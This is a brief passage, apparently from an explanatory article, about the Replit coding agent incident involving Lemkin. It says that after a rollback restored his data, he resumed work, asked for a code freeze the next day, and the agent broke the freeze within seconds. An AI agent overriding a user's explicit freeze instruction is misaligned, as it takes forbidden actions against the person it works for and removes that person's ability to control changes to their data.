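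A successful recovery can also make a system seem safer than it is. After the rollback restored his data, Lemkin resumed work with Replit on 19 July, though with less enthusiasm. The next day he asked for another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.
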